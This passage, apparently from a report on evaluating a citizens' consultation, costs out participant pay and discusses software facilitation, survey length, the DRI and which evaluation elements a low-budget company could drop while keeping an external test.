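Suppose each survey takes 45 minutes, the briefing and videos take three hours, and participants earn $20 an hour. If everyone completes everything, participants' pay totals $187,500, with $112,500 for the discussion arm and $75,000 for the two comparison arms combined. Recruitment, experts, coders and the evaluator cost extra. DemocracyNext, which publishes a guide to running citizens' assemblies, says skilled facilitators and payments to members take up a significant part of an assembly's budget.

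Software can do the job of facilitators, as it did at Meta's forum, but somewhat less well. The observer from Democracy Technologies saw groups sit in silence because people didn't realise they could give up the rest of their 45-second turn. Some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing, even after repeated prompts.

The surveys are also demanding, and tired participants give careless answers. The OECD advises organisers to set aside time for surveys without overburdening participants. Each person could answer a random half of the knowledge questions and three of the six requests, which would still give good averages for each arm. This shortcut wouldn't work for the DRI, which compares people's answers to the same statements. If the surveys are still too long, the evaluator should drop the DRI before dropping the six requests, because the requests show more directly whether people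 can apply the rule they chose.

A company with a much smaller budget can save the most money by claiming less. To show that participants were informed when they decided, it needs only a good test at the end. It needs comparison arms only if it also claims that the consultation informed them, or that discussion did more than reading. If it makes neither claim, it could do without the survey-only and briefing arms, the coding of recordings and the survey six months later. It should still keep the recordings so that somebody else can code them.

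Even the cheapest version should keep the critic's questions, the six requests, the check on the drafted clause and the published reasons for rejections. Someone outside the company should set the conditions for failure and mark the answers. The OECD says that small processes with little funding should at least use its standard questionnaires for participants and organisers. These help show whether people felt respected, but a company that kept only the questionnaires would have no test that participants could fail.
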